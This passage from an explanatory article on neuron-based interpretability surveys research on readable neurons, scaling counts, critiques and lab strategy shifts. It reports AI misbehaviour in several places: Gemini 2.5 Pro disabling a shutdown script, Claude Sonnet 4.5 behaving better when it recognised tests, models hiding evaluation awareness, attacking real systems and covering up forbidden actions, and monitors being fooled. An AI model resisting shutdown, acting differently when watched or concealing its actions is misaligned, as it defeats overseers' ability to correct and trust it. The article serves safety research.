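Goodfire's tests of descriptions mostly concern what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a separate study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about password cracking and in text about who wrote the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because a well-known password-cracking tool is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is John's. The neuron seems as arbitrary as the cat-and-car neuron when judged only by its inputs, and an automatically written description of when it is active does not mention John.

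A neuron contributes to the output by adding a fixed list of numbers multiplied by its activation. The "John" neuron raises the score for "John" when its activation is negative. If each unit of activation lowered the score by 0.5, an activation of −3 would raise it by 1.5. The neuron's contribution therefore points in one direction, however varied the texts that activate it.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model recall a fact incorrectly, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

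So a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. But explaining why the model gave a certain answer requires finding all the relevant neurons and working out how their effects combine, and a list of accurate labels is not enough for that.

### More neurons in larger models

The length of such a list depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post published on 28 November, extends Goodfire's first test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It reports how many neurons each model has to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

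In all four families of dense models, which do not divide their neurons into experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
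|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons contribute to a single token. Reading their descriptions at one per second would take more than three days, and the reader would then know what each neuron does but not how their contributions together produced the token.

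The count also makes the model that Goodfire tested look less sparse. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router selects. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai includes it, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12%.

The router may also make neurons seem more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will respond to a narrow range of things partly because they receive little else. When inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard sorting method in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. But inneratom-ai does not assume the same is true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the input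 token.

The count may overstate the difficulty. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit allows a smaller absolute increase (0.058 for a model with a loss of 2, compared with 0.087 for one with a loss of 3). Part of the growth in the count may come from this stricter limit. The test also selects neurons by how strongly they activate, and a method that selected them by their effect on the answer might need fewer.

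More importantly, the count covers everything that affects the model's prediction, while an explanation may concern only one choice, such as "Austin" over "Sacramento", so it can be much shorter. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for describing a model's activity, and used this to trace circuits of neurons.

The post invited criticism, particularly from Goodfire, but had no comments a day after it appeared. A planned second study will test Cammarata's estimate of 90%. The post's result is compatible with that estimate, since every neuron in a model could have one clear function while the number of neurons involved in each word kept growing.

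### A terabyte and a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already argued that no description of a large model could be both complete and short enough to use. They point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, a billion times the size of an explanation that a person can keep in mind, which takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have used something far smaller in its place.

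Hendrycks and Hiscott think that shortening the explanation by leaving out details would remove the part that matters most for safety. Much of a model's complexity deals with unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and dangerous behaviour often arises in such cases. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task. When the researchers changed the format of the task slightly, the components performed worse, which suggests that other parts of the model were also involved.

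Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study AI the way meteorologists study weather, without tracking individual molecules. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

Their argument resembles Lillicrap and Kording's, and it too is strongest against explanations of a whole network. People often use bodies of knowledge too large to hold in mind, as when a lawyer looks up the few pages of a law library that bear on a case. This would work for a neural network only if a reader could tell which parts are relevant. A law library has an index and is arranged to keep related matters together, but in a network an obscure neuron may affect an answer without anyone thinking to check it.

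The hopeful case does not always require a complete explanation either. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the goal to an MRI scan. A doctor can use a scan to find a tumour without explaining the rest of the body, and Amodei hoped for a similar check that would probably detect a wide range of faults in a model, such as a tendency to deceive. He bet that such a check would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

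As early evidence, Amodei described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. He also reported that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

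Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the comparison supports their approach, because an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active and does not trace thoughts from neuron to neuron. A clear scan also reassures a patient only if it would have revealed the disease. The teams in Anthropic's exercise knew there was a fault to find, whereas someone checking a new model does not know whether it has one, or what kind.

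### AI agents as readers

A machine could read an explanation that is too long for a person. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25 years without a break to examine all 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed would finish in just over nine days. Cammarata expects researchers to test explanations on this scale, and Goodfire's agents have already written descriptions of individual neurons. Amodei described earlier AI systems that labelled features, which made it practical to name millions.

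An agent might read 286,000 neuron descriptions and report that a model refused a request because it recognised a dangerous chemical. A person can understand this report but cannot follow the reasoning behind it, and the agent is itself a network that nobody can fully explain. Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes afterwards also applies, because the report is a summary and may be wrong in the case that matters.

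Researchers can check such a report without trusting the agent by testing the report's predictions, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. If the agent says a concept caused the refusal, removing that concept should stop the refusal. A claim that nothing in the model would ever lead it to deceive anyone is much harder to test, because it covers every situation the model might be used in.

Another approach translates a model's activations directly into sentences, without interpreting individual neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has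 to carry information about the original activations.

Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods. They also found that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it.

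The researchers acknowledge that the method's training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. A description could contain a false statement, and the second model could still reconstruct the activations from other words in it. The two models might even come to use a phrase as a private code. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh warns that such a tool "can hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor". The descriptions did grow more informative during training. Agreement with other methods makes a particular finding more credible, but without such support even a fluent description is only a hypothesis.

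### Two laboratories change course

By the time Cammarata published his essay, one of the largest interpretability teams had stopped trying to explain whole networks. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team would concentrate on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge methods by whether they helped solve those problems. The team is led by Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the modular addition network. Earlier that year, he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

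In the announcement, the team said it was disappointed with the progress of attempts at full explanation, including its own. Models had begun to use tools and reason at length, which made the computations behind their behaviour far more complicated. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often took over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2, so the experiment did not clearly show what the disabled part had done. Inherently readable models showed no sign of becoming efficient enough to use for the most capable systems.

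The team had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda said that he had learned little from the first half of that year because nobody knew how much a better score mattered. When the team tried them on practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept that researchers already had in mind.

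Nanda's favourite example of a simpler method comes from Anthropic. In the company's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test and subtracted its activations for a prompt about talking to a real user. They subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the safety tests, to make the model less likely to treat them as tests. The misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

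The researchers did this with very little understanding of how Sonnet works, and found that the original result was misleading. The new figure is also uncertain. Google DeepMind's post points out that the subtracted list might have contained something related to misalignment, in which case the intervention itself could have caused some of the bad behaviour. The team does not think this happened here, but says that researchers have to check for it.

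The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its tasks and to allow the shutdown. Once they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Google DeepMind's team thinks that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team's successes so far have come from the readable structure, and it is willing to leave much of the rest unexplained. It therefore concedes part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, and it cannot use its tools to rule out a danger that lies among the messy rules. Nanda has given up hope of reverse-engineering a model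 completely enough to say "for sure there's no deception there".

Even a tool that does well on a practical test may fail when it matters. The post's hypothetical example is a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and still miss a model that deceived people strategically.

In comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that asking research to produce benefits within ten years would discourage the open-ended curiosity behind major discoveries. The critic said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another critic, a long-time sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. The team acknowledges that it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AI safe, and says some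 researchers should continue the more ambitious work.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by dividing them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and partial ones were now urgently needed.

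One reason is that developers can no longer rely as much on what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the reasoning was enough to explain what Gemini 2.5 Pro had done, but it would not be for a model that did not write out the relevant steps. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" during such incidents, and its internal activity may be the only record.

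Readable neurons could be useful even if they never make a whole model readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that further training had hidden in a model. Finally, they helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide that knowledge instead of removing it.

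Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
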